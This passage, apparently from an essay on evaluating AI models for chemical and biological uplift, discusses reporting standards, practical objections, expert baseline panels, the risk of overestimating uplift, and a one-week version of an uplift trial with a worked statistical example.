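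Standards for reporting are less developed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for how companies report chemical and biological evaluations. Its first version concentrates on benchmarks and offers only preliminary advice on uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines* has 33 guidelines for uplift trials but deliberately leaves out other methods. Neither helps much when a company can't run a trial and has to ask experts for a baseline, the situation in which hindsight bias is most harmful.

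### Practical objections

The expense of a large trial is a good reason not to run one for every model, but most of the procedure is inexpensive. Writing a decision rule and collecting forecasts takes a few hours. A staged panel costs little more than an ordinary one, because the same experts answer the same questions in a different order.

Release schedules are a harder problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that companies sometimes test models under significant time pressure before release. But the control group doesn't use the new model, so a company can measure the baseline while the model is still in training. To keep the groups comparable, it should recruit everyone at once, assign them at random and schedule the control group first. The gap between testing the two groups should be short, because search engines and people's skills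 change.

METR suggests a continuous trial as one option, with new participants joining as new models come out. It also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because filters for dangerous content can take months to develop.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a human trial only when the prediction crosses a set limit. This may work eventually, but there is too little data to rely on it now. Their review lists only nine uplift ratios, from five evaluations that used different tasks. A formula that uses several benchmarks could fit those nine ratios almost perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

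The panel doesn't have to consist of leading specialists, who are scarce. In an earlier study by DellaVigna and Pope, the average forecast of 208 academics beat 96% of individual forecasts, and more prominent academics were no more accurate. PhD students tended to do best, according to Behavioral Scientist. The forecasts were about what motivates people to work, not biology, but the results support using several recent learners to estimate the baseline. The company can then save its specialists for grading, which requires recognising subtle mistakes.

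A company can't publish dangerous tasks and answers, but it can safely publish the time allowed, the number of people in each group, the tools, the baseline date and the decision rule. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that companies' safety documents often omit whether participants had a day or a week. For material that can't be published, Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to hold confidential pre-registrations and review the methods before data collection starts. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* discusses how much detail to report about biological evaluations.

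The most serious objection is that these precautions against hindsight could make evaluators overestimate uplift. An expert who has heard repeatedly that people underestimate difficulty may start to call everything difficult. Suppose 50% of people would succeed without the model and 55% with it. A panel that puts the baseline at 5% will report 50 points of uplift instead of 5.

The choice of task can have the same effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer tasks that few or no people can complete without AI, and suggest adding obstacles, such as mislabelled samples, that a control group would find hard to diagnose. Such a task can show whether a model can help at all. But it will exaggerate uplift if attackers wouldn't face those obstacles, particularly if researchers choose ones they expect the model to overcome.

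A company can test for overcorrection by mixing in some tasks that most of a control group has already solved. If the panel estimates that few people could solve those, its low estimates for other tasks aren't credible either.

### A version for one week

A team with one week can run the procedure in the same order on a smaller scale. It needs to already have a list of willing participants and ethics approval for this type of study, because it can't arrange either within the week.

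- **Monday:** The team describes the person, tools, time and date, and chooses a harmless task of similar difficulty. It writes the decision rule and collects separate forecasts from at least five people. Someone outside the team keeps dated copies.
- **Tuesday and Wednesday:** Ten people attempt the task without the model. Meanwhile, five experts who haven't seen the model's output estimate the baseline for the harmless task and for the real one.
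- **Thursday:** The team runs the model alone on the harmless task several times. Two graders mark its answers and the participants' answers without knowing which are which. The experts then see the model's output on the real task and give their second estimates.
- **Friday:** Someone spends the morning searching the record. The team applies the decision rule and only then writes its explanation.

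With only ten people, it makes sense to put them all in the control group, working without the model. Two groups of five would be too small to learn much from, but a single group of ten is enough to detect a badly inflated baseline. If the experts estimate 70% and only two of the ten succeed, the experts are almost certainly wrong, because a true rate of 70% would produce two or fewer successes only about 0.2% of the time. That result is still compatible with any baseline from about 3% to 56%, so it doesn't give a precise figure.

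The model's score alone then has to stand in for the success rate of people who use it. Novices often do worse than the model, so this usually overestimates uplift. It can also underestimate uplift if skilled users correct the model's mistakes.

*Principles and Guidelines* warns against applying only part of its standard, because strength in one part of a study doesn't make up for a gap in another. The one-week version can justify temporary safeguards, but it can't show that a model gives no meaningful uplift. If the company adds safeguards on this evidence, it should also set a date for a proper trial, so that they don't become permanent on the basis of a rough estimate.
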